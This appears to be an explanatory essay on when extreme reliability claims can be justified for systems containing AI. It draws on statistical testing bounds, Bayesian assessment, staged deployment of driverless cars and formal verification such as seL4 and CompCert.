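# Where extremely high reliability can be guaranteed in AI systems, and where it cannot

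## What an extreme reliability guarantee says

An extreme reliability guarantee is a claim that a system will fail no more often than a very small stated rate, with grounds for believing that rate. "Extreme" here means at most 10^-7 failures per hour, or one expected failure in ten million hours of operation, or an equally small chance of failure at each use. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the same threshold and calls failure rates below it "ultrareliability". Aircraft flight controls must meet requirements of this kind. Whether a system that contains AI could have such a guarantee depends on which part of the system the guarantee covers.

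A guarantee of extreme reliability has to be given before a system is used, and it is much harder to obtain than a good safety record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) reports that the recorded fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) distinguishes the reliability that systems achieve from the reliability that anyone can justify claiming in advance, which it puts far lower. Competent engineers made strong claims for recent airliners that proved correct in service, but no less competent engineers got the Ariane 5 rocket wrong.

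### The terms of a claim

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "failure" to mean a departure from what a system should do, and "fault" to mean the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Without one, two people can look at the same output and disagree about whether anything failed.

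Engineers measure reliability in two main ways. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of exposure, and it suits equipment that works continuously. Littlewood's example is aircraft flight control, with a requirement of 10^-9 failures per flight hour. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a given occasion when it is needed. It suits equipment that is needed only occasionally, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. The figure for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was 10^-3 per demand.

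A software failure rate always depends partly on the program's surroundings. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until somebody corrects the fault. The failure is uncertain only because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, called the mix of inputs a system receives in real use, with their frequencies, its operational profile. If one input triggers a fault, and it makes up a millionth of the traffic in one office and a hundredth in another, the same code has a failure probability of 10^-6 in the first and 10^-2 in the second.

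AI makes both the specification and the operational profile harder to write. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the component until its errors on the examples are small, but even a perfect score on those examples would not guarantee the right answer on the next one. Designers often want such components because they can work in an open world, an environment whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. The National Academies contrast this with a closed world, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled. A city street is an open world because it may contain obstacles and vehicles unlike any in the training data, and no one can write down its complete operational profile.

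A safety case is the document that brings claims and evidence together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

### From one in a thousand to one in a trillion

Bloomfield and Rushby attach rough labels to four levels of assurance. They call the allocation speculative, because the level a system needs depends on how many copies are in use and how much harm each failure does. The labels are still a convenient scale for comparison. The last two columns below are simple calculations, and the final one assumes eight billion people.

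| Level | Label | One copy running non-stop, rate per hour | Everyone on Earth using it once a day, chance per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | Weak | A failure every six weeks | 8 million failures a day |
| 10^-6 | Modest | A failure every 114 years | 8,000 failures a day |
| 10^-9 | Strong | A failure every 114,000 years | 8 failures a day |
| 10^-12 | Exceptional | A failure every 114 million years | A failure every four months |

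Extreme reliability, as defined above, begins between the modest and strong levels of assurance. The level a system needs depends on the stakes. A table by the software engineer John Musa, reproduced in RIT course slides, pairs a failure rate of 10^-3 per hour with failures that cost about $1,000, 10^-6 with failures that kill one or two people, and 10^-9 with failures that kill hundreds. Weak assurance is therefore a sensible target for a great deal of office software, and Sizewell B's protection software had to meet the same level, measured per demand. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve 10^-12 for risks to human existence, though Littlewood had heard the same figure mentioned for some railway applications.

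The reliability target for self-driving cars depends on how much safer than human drivers they must be. American roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. If self-driving cars had to be ten times safer, the limit would be one fatal accident per billion miles, or 3 × 10^-8 per hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept only a tenfold improvement. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would hold cars to the same standard as airliners or a stricter one.

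### Why the unit matters

How often a service fails depends on how many requests it handles as well as on the failure rate per request. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Suppose that a service of roughly that size has 1.2 billion weekly users, that each sends one request a week, and that one request in a million goes wrong. The service would then have 1,200 failures a week, or one every eight and a half minutes, but any one user would wait 19,000 years on average to meet a failure. A company could honestly advertise the 19,000-year figure while its incident team dealt with 1,200 failures a week. For the service as a whole to fail no more than 10^-7 times per hour, each request would need a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10^-14.

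Long tasks raise the same difficulty within a single system. If each input has probability p of causing a failure, and p stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. Butler and Finelli applied this to a control computer that takes in ten inputs a second. It handles 360,000 inputs over a ten-hour mission, so a failure probability limit of 10^-9 for the mission becomes 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. By the same formula, an AI agent that takes 1,000 independent steps to finish a job, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each, will fail at about 63% of its jobs.

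Even an official label may not show whether a failure rate is per use or per hour. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 4 means a probability of dangerous failure between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per demand. For one that works continuously, it means less than 10^-8 per hour. The two limits roughly agree if demands come about once a year, because a year has nearly 10^4 hours. At one demand an hour, they differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

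The National Academies compare the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10^-9 that critical subsystems can have. They judge the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The gap is enormous, but the comparison needs care because the first rate counts mislabelled pictures and the second counts subsystem failures. A car that mislabels a pedestrian in one camera frame may get the next frame right, or it may get the next hundred wrong for the same reason. Converting errors per picture into failures per hour therefore requires a model of how successive errors are correlated, and that model needs its own evidence.

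### Three grounds for a guarantee

A guarantee can rest on a proof, on observation, or on how people built the system. Each supports a different kind of claim and can fail in a different way.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input, given a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. Within that model, the chance of failure is zero, which no amount of testing could show. Littlewood accepted that a trustworthy proof would make a program "perfectly reliable" with respect to failures caused by mistakes in implementing the specification. He also noted that the proof may contain an error, or the specification may not capture what the engineers wanted. If the proof is wrong, the true failure rate could be anything.

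Observation gives a statistical bound on failure. Testers run the system on inputs drawn from its operational profile, count the failures, and conclude, for instance, that the probability of failure on demand is below 10^-3 with 99% confidence. This doesn't require understanding how the system works internally, so the method applies as readily to learned components as to any others. The amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed and soon becomes impractical. The bound also holds only for the profile sampled. In 2000, Littlewood wrote that he knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

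The remaining ground for confidence, and the one aviation relies on most, is how the system was built. Engineers analyse the hazards, keep the critical parts small, review and analyse the design, and argue that few or no faults can remain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as the core of assurance for critical systems, with testing in support, because testing alone cannot reach the required levels. Littlewood was more sceptical. He wrote that good practice is necessary but that there was no evidence it suffices for figures like 10^-9, and that even good data on a development process would describe only its average product. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Bloomfield and Rushby require a near-complete understanding of the particular system as well as a good process. They consider that understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, whose inner workings emerge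 from training and stay opaque, so this is the ground that learned components are least able to provide.

Real cases combine all three kinds of evidence. For Sizewell B, the evidence came from the production process, extensive testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Some of the more complex code could not be analysed this way, and the tests did not match the demands of real operation. The experts concluded that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, but not the 10^-4 originally required. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant found that 10^-3 was enough.

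### The rate and the confidence in it

A guarantee such as "we are 99% sure that there will be fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands" makes a claim about the system, the failure rate, and a claim about the evidence, the 99% confidence. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) showed how much damage follows from treating the confidence level as a minor detail.

Twelve experts judged the safety function of a nuclear system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its probability of failure on demand was below 10^-2, but the average probability implied by their beliefs was 10^-2. This is because uncertainty about a small number is lopsided. If the best guess is 0.003, the true value can be at most 0.003 lower but could be much higher.

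A short formula gives the worst case. Suppose an assessor believes, with confidence 1 − x, that the probability of failure on demand is below y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability y if the belief is right and fails every time if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

When the claimed failure probability y is tiny, the bound is almost equal to the doubt x. A claim of 10^-9 held with 99% confidence therefore gives a bound of about one in a hundred. To support a requirement of 10^-3 with a claim of 10^-4, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. For a requirement of 10^-5, the confidence must exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

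That reading is deliberately harsh, since few overrated systems fail every time. If the assessor could also show that the true figure was no more than 100 times worse than the claimed one, 99% confidence would give a bound of about 2y, which is close to the original guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether anything limits how wrong the claim can be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention arguments for such a limit but warn that they are harder to defend. They look harder still to defend for a learned component because, according to the National Academies, nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data.

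### Questions to put to any guarantee

Musa and Ackerman's example of a full reliability statement is 95% confidence that the probability of 1,000 processor hours without failure, in a defined environment, is at least 0.995, which is equivalent to a failure rate of about 5 × 10^-6 per hour. Official requirements are often less complete. A report by STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, cites a rule that the emergency shutdown of a reactor must fail less than once in 10^5 demands "with a good confidence". The rule specifies the function, the unit and the rate, but gives no figure for the confidence. A reader can find what a guarantee leaves out by asking five questions.

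- **What counts as failure?** A train that halts because its signalling has broken down has failed safely, and a claim about dangerous failures excludes it. The boundary of the system matters too. Many disasters come from parts that each met their own requirements and interacted badly, so a guarantee for every part is not yet a guarantee for the whole.
- **In what environment?** The answer should be an operational profile, or at least a description of conditions precise enough for someone to notice when the system has left them.
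- **At what rate, and per what?** Per hour, per request, per mile and per mission can differ by many powers of ten, and so can the figures for one user and for all users together.
- **With what confidence?** A rate with no stated confidence is half a claim. If there is a confidence figure, ask also how bad things could be if the claim is wrong.
- **On which assumptions?** For a proof, these include the specification and the model of the machine. For a statistical bound, the main one is that the future will resemble the period of observation, which a software update, a change in the users or a new kind of attack can make false overnight.

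## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The longer a system runs without failing, the lower the failure rate that testing can support. Suppose a system's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). This chance is about 5% when λt is 3, so a system with a failure rate above 3/t would pass the test less than about 5% of the time. Engineers who have run a system for t hours without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 3/t. For a system that works on demand, n successes in a row give a bound of about 3/n on the probability of failure per demand.

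| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last column is valid only if each copy is tested on its own independent sample of the operational profile, because a thousand copies replaying the same recorded inputs provide no more evidence than one.

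Raising the confidence level takes much less extra testing than demonstrating a lower failure rate. After a test of length t with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/t at 95% confidence and 4.6/t at 99%, so demonstrating the same rate at 99% takes about 50% more testing. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much. If the program fails once during the test and the engineers don't change it, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/t. If they repair the fault, they have a new program, and strictly the test has to start again from zero.

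IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, its top grade. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Under the 3/t rule, the amount of testing needed depends heavily on the type of function. An emergency shutdown system could reach the threshold of SIL 4 with 30,000 successful test demands, but a controller that works continuously would need 300 million failure-free hours.

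### Why some sources give 115,000 years

The testing time often quoted for a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour is 115,000 years, or about a billion hours. This is about a third of the figure in the table because it corresponds to a lower confidence level.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's belief about the failure rate (the prior) and revises it as evidence arrives. They imagined an observer with no view at all, who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

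t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a billion hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another billion without one. On the same assumptions, a billion failure-free hours give 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour, and 3 billion give 95%. A 115,000-year demonstration of 10^-9 would therefore leave a 37% chance that the rate is higher.

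### What makes a test valid

The 3/t rule assumes that the test inputs follow the real operational profile. Suppose that one real input in a million is of a kind the testers never generate, and that the program fails on every such input. Its true failure probability is at least 10^-6, but a billion tests could pass without a failure. However many tests are run, they cannot justify claiming a failure probability below the share of real use they leave out. To claim extreme reliability from testing alone, the testers need a profile that is accurate even for events rarer than one in ten million.

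Someone also has to judge each result correctly, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound only doubles, to 6/t. But if the judge always passes one kind of failure, the tests give no bound on that kind. This is a real danger when one language model grades another and both have the same blind spot. If the judge wrongly flags one good output in 10,000, a run of 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms, and somebody must investigate them all without dismissing a real failure as another false alarm.

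Test results also support a reliability claim only if future use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, so a record built up before an update does not automatically carry over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an assessor can rely on earlier evidence when an autonomous vehicle moves to new conditions. In its example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the system and has good reason to think the new conditions are somewhat easier. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off because of doubt about whether the old evidence still applies.

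The confidence that successful tests justify depends on whether the tests are assumed to be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares an assessor who assumes independence with a conservative one who does not. Their confidence is almost the same at first. As successes accumulate, the one who assumes independence approaches certainty, while the conservative assessor's confidence peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may be a sign that each test is repeating the last one.

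### The search for a shortcut

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, examined several possible substitutes for the missing years of testing. They rejected each as a way to establish extreme reliability.

Debugging makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first and leaves the rare ones. A reliability growth model uses the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program is after each repair. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the predicted average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

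Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. They assumed that it would keep falling at the same pace until the program met a flight-control requirement of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission. On that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years (the match with the table above is a coincidence).

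Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure at the same level of reliability. A flight-control program already takes in ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers have little room to speed it up. Faster testing is more promising for an AI system that makes a few separate decisions a day, if earlier decisions don't affect later ones and an automatic judge can keep up with the tests.

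How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. In one design, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. Butler and Finelli supposed that each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. The system's probability of failure in an hour is then about 10^-8 if the versions fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about 10^-2 if they don't. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow.

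Testing also cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates where independence matters most. Suppose each version fails 10^-5 times per hour and two fail together 10^-7 times per hour. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so testers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the joint failure rate at about 10^-10 per hour, a thousand times too low. Measuring the joint rate directly would require the impractically long tests that combining versions was meant to avoid.

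A developer's good record is not enough either. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the expected probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was optimistic, because it assumes that all the projects are alike and that someone has confirmed each past success.

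They accepted that good design may well produce extreme reliability, but argued that nobody could know this until the system had been used a great deal. Combining several kinds of evidence would only slightly raise the level of reliability that engineers can justify claiming. They therefore advised designing the wider system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software.

### What prior confidence adds

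A short test can support a high reliability claim if the observer already believes strongly that the system is reliable, but then most of the final confidence comes from that prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement for a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, with only 1,000 hours of testing available. In one case they worked through, an observer had to put the chance at 46% before the test to reach 50% after it, so the test added four percentage points.

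Assessors also find it hard to put a whole prior into numbers. They may have good grounds for saying "we are 95% sure that this program has no dangerous faults", but no idea how often it would fail if they were wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them stop there. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, took the probability P that a system is free of faults and assumed the worst about everything else. If the system does have faults, let it fail with probability q on each demand. After n successes, the chance of surviving m more demands is

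[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The method uses the value of q that makes the prediction worst. This is an intermediate value, at which a fault is rare enough for the test to miss but common enough to cause a failure later. A large q worsens the prediction little because the test would almost certainly have exposed such a bad system, and so does a tiny q because the system will rarely fail.

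The table below applies the formula to hours instead of demands. Its top row uses Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior view.

| Belief in no faults before testing | Chance of surviving n more hours after n without failure | Chance of surviving 10n more | Failure-free hours before the chance of failure in the next hour is 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 50% | 9% | 1 billion |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 280 million |
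| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 39 million |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 19 million |
| 99% | 99.75% | 99.3% | 3.7 million |

If an assessor is already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n failure-free hours can support about 10n more hours of operation. An assessor with no prior view would need 190n hours of testing to be 95% sure that the system would survive the same 10n hours. This comparison overstates the test's contribution. A fault-free system never fails, so the prior alone guarantees at least a 95% chance of survival over any period, and the test adds only the last 1.4 percentage points.

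According to the final column, an assessor with 95% prior confidence still needs 19 million failure-free hours, or about 2,200 years for one copy, to get the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10^-9. Getting it down to 10^-7 takes 190,000 hours, which 100 copies could log in 80 days. Prior confidence can therefore make it practical to test for the threshold of extreme reliability, if someone can justify the 95%.

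Strigini and Povyakalo suggested two sources of evidence that a system is probably fault-free. A developer might show that earlier products of the same process were fault-free, or that the checks used on the new product catch a known, very high share of faults. They conceded that few organisations have such data, and that nobody can be certain an old product was fault-free. They also accepted that a single failure invalidates the argument, because the probability of no faults drops to zero. They saw this as a strength, since engineers who see a supposedly perfect system fail should take it out of service.

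A prior that looks cautious can make an assessor overconfident. Suppose an assessor assumes that, if a program has faults, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This seems pessimistic, because a faulty program would then fail half the time on average. But such a program would soon fail under test, so even a short run of successes makes the assessor far too confident that the program has no faults.

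For most learned components, a high probability of having no faults is unattainable. An image classifier that mislabels 5% of its test pictures, for example, has faults in the ordinary sense. But Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that violate a safety requirement, so a narrower claim could still hold, such as that no mislabelled picture can make the vehicle exceed a speed limit. Confidence in that claim would have to come from the design around the classifier.

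### Staged deployment

Accident-free mileage alone is an impractical way to show that driverless cars are safe, as *CUBICS* (2026) notes. Developers usually start with a few vehicles and expand as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) models this practice mathematically. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the chance of completing the next stage without an accident, and the operator makes that next stage short enough to keep the bound acceptably high.

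With 90% prior confidence that the system has no faults, the chance of a failure during a stage as long as all earlier operation is at most 2.6%. For a stage one-tenth as long, it is at most 0.4%, so the operator can choose between expanding faster and keeping the risk lower. Updates complicate the plan because the earlier record comes from a different version of the system. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), later work lets assessors reuse some of that evidence if they can argue that the change was an improvement.

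Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, rejects the whole approach. In *SCSC Talk* (2022) he argued that it exposes "public road users to undue risk", whether the operator relies on miles driven or on a belief that the system is probably perfect. Releasing updates in phases has the same problem. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that safety testing with no driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this. Koopman would build the safety case step by step instead of using road driving as the test.

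Defenders of the Bayesian version can reply that it requires evidence for the prior before the first vehicle drives, makes the risk of each stage explicit, and keeps early exposure small. Refusing any early operation also does harm if the vehicles would have saved lives. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) described the choice as partly an ethical one about transferring risk between present and future road users.

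Koopman's objection is clearly right when the argument rests on mileage alone. Without a prior view of the system's reliability, a stage as long as all earlier operation has a 50% chance of containing a failure. The objection is weaker against the Bayesian version, because most of the assurance there comes from the prior, and the evidence for the prior is a safety case of the kind Koopman wants. The two sides still disagree about whether an operator may expose the public to the remaining 5% or 10% of doubt, and calculating that exposure doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

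### When a certified design is much worse than claimed

The same doubt affects systems that have already passed certification. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asked what a passenger should believe about a newly certified airliner. Suppose that 90% of new models meet their claim of at most 10^-7 accidents per flight, but 10% are far worse, at 10^-2. With no other knowledge, the passenger faces a risk of up to

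0.9 × 10^-7 + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3.

This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt, as in the worst-case formula of Bloomfield and colleagues. The 10% and the 10^-2 are illustrations, not estimates of how often aviation regulators go wrong. Regulators do make such errors, and *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case.

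Safe operation quickly rules out the worst designs. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the design is almost certainly not one that fails once in 100 flights, and the passenger's risk in Strigini's example falls to about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the doubtful designs instead fail once in 10,000 flights, they add only 10^-5 to the initial risk, but 1,000 safe flights barely reduce that amount. On the most pessimistic assumption about their failure rate, they still contribute about 4 × 10^-5 after 1,000 safe flights. Reducing that contribution to 10^-7 takes around 400,000 safe flights, or a little over a year for a fleet making 1,000 flights a day.

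Strigini also showed why regulators are right to welcome evidence that looks superfluous. A developer who claims an accident probability of 10^-7 might add a backup claim that the probability cannot exceed 10^-4 even if the main analysis is wrong. The backup claim would add nothing if the main claim were certain, but with 10% doubt about the main claim, it cuts the initial risk from 10^-3 to 10^-5. It is most useful at launch, before there is an operating record, because safe flights gradually rule out the same bad designs.

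### A proposal to certify AI by statistical bounds

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators certify AI systems by a measured bound on their failure rate. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests whether the system meets these requirements, without needing access to its internal workings.

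The test uses a method called RoMA, which takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies at random. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. If they do not, it tries a mathematical transformation that may make them fit one. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs in one category and averages the results. It then bounds the error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can be from the true one.

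Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. They divide this allowance between glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, weighting each by how often a car meets it. The example is a proof of concept, and they certified no real system and gave no sample size. By Hoeffding's inequality, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures to get the margin of error down to 10^-9 with 99% confidence, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Counting failures would need 4.6 billion pictures without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are notoriously conservative, but at this level the method needs half a billion times as many pictures as counting.

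The assumption that scores follow a normal distribution matters even more. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10^-9 lies six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies just over three away. A statistical check on those samples can show that the middle of the curve fits, but the estimate depends on a part of the curve that no sample reached. Any forecast of rare model behaviour from common behaviour has to extrapolate in a similar way. Levy and Perl report close agreement with exact calculations in cases small enough to calculate. For a language model given text with typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% where the true value was 94.61%. That is a good estimate of a failure rate near 5%, but the error is over a million times larger than 10^-9. The scores in that experiment also often failed the normality check, and the method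 can offer no formal guarantee when that happens.

The certificate also covers less than the word "safe" suggests. RoMA starts from pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original picture. It applies random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl warn that sampling could miss a narrow region where the network fails badly. The certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range. The method also measures errors per picture, not failures per hour of driving.

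The procedure is much more practical for modest claims. For a failure probability of 10^-3, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 million pictures, and a plain count requires 4,600 without a failure. A regulator could repeat either test after every update.

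## Proving software correct, and what the proof takes for granted

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, including inputs too rare for any test to produce, so it can support much stronger claims than testing can, provided its assumptions are true. These assumptions, such as the specification and the mathematical description of the machine, make up its trusted base. When researchers have found bugs in verified systems, the cause has usually been an error in the trusted base or in code outside the proof.

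### How a proof covers every input

This short C function should return the absolute value of a whole number:

```
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

Proving an absolute-value function correct takes five steps. The engineers first write a specification: the result is never negative, and it equals either x or −x. They then choose a mathematical model of what each machine operation does. Suppose this model treats x as a whole number of any size. Third, they write the proof, which has two cases. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise it returns x, which is zero or more. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers them all, while a test with x = −7 covers only −7. Next, a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each step of the proof. Finally, the engineers list the trusted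 base, which here consists of the specification, the model and the proof assistant.

The proof is valid, but the function has a bug. Most computers store an int in 32 bits, which can hold numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart in that range, and negating it on a typical processor gives the same negative number. A model with 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the bug, because the first case of the proof fails for that input. The engineers could then change the code, or add a condition to the specification forbidding callers to pass the lowest number. If they add the condition, somebody has to prove that every caller respects it.

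Ten million random tests would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting the bad input. A computer could try all 4.3 billion values of x fairly quickly, but a function with two such inputs has 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. Trying them all would take 585 years at a billion a second.

A loop may run any number of times, so its proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by storing the largest it has read so far. The invariant is that the stored number is at least as large as every number already read. This is true after the first number, and each pass keeps it true, so it holds at the end of a list of any length.

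### seL4 and CompCert

The two classic cases of verified software are an operating system kernel and a compiler. The kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and that its proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

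*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows, so the verified code never overflows a buffer or follows an invalid pointer. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's startup code and some assembly routines were correct. For some processors, later work removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled code matches the C code. Other proofs showed that the specification enforces security properties, such as preventing a program from changing memory it has no permission to change.

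CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France in roughly six person-years. Its correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The main theorem is that if CompCert produces a compiled program, that program will behave in a way that the source program allows, so mistakes in the source can carry over. "Behave" here covers a program's inputs and outputs and whether it ever stops, but not how long it takes. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject a program, and it gives no guarantee about source code whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined.

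### Where bugs turned up in verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert against ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool they developed to write random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

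CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Another problem arose because the model of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that did not exist on the real chip, although the next tool in the chain rejected it. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong-code bug in the version then under development, a result no other compiler in the study matched.

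*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

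Even a standard model of the machine, shared by many projects, can have bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof by AI agents about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the Sail model of RISC-V (a widely used formal description of that family of processors), and one in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean. Any earlier proof that relied on the faulty part of the model was about a machine that behaves differently from a real RISC-V processor.

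Compilers remain a weak point for any proof about source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) treats compiler bugs as a threat to zkVMs, systems that produce a mathematical certificate that a program ran correctly. If the compiler has already changed the program's meaning, the certificate is for the wrong program. To find realistic cases, an AI agent took known bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and spent up to four hours trying to trigger each one from valid Rust code.

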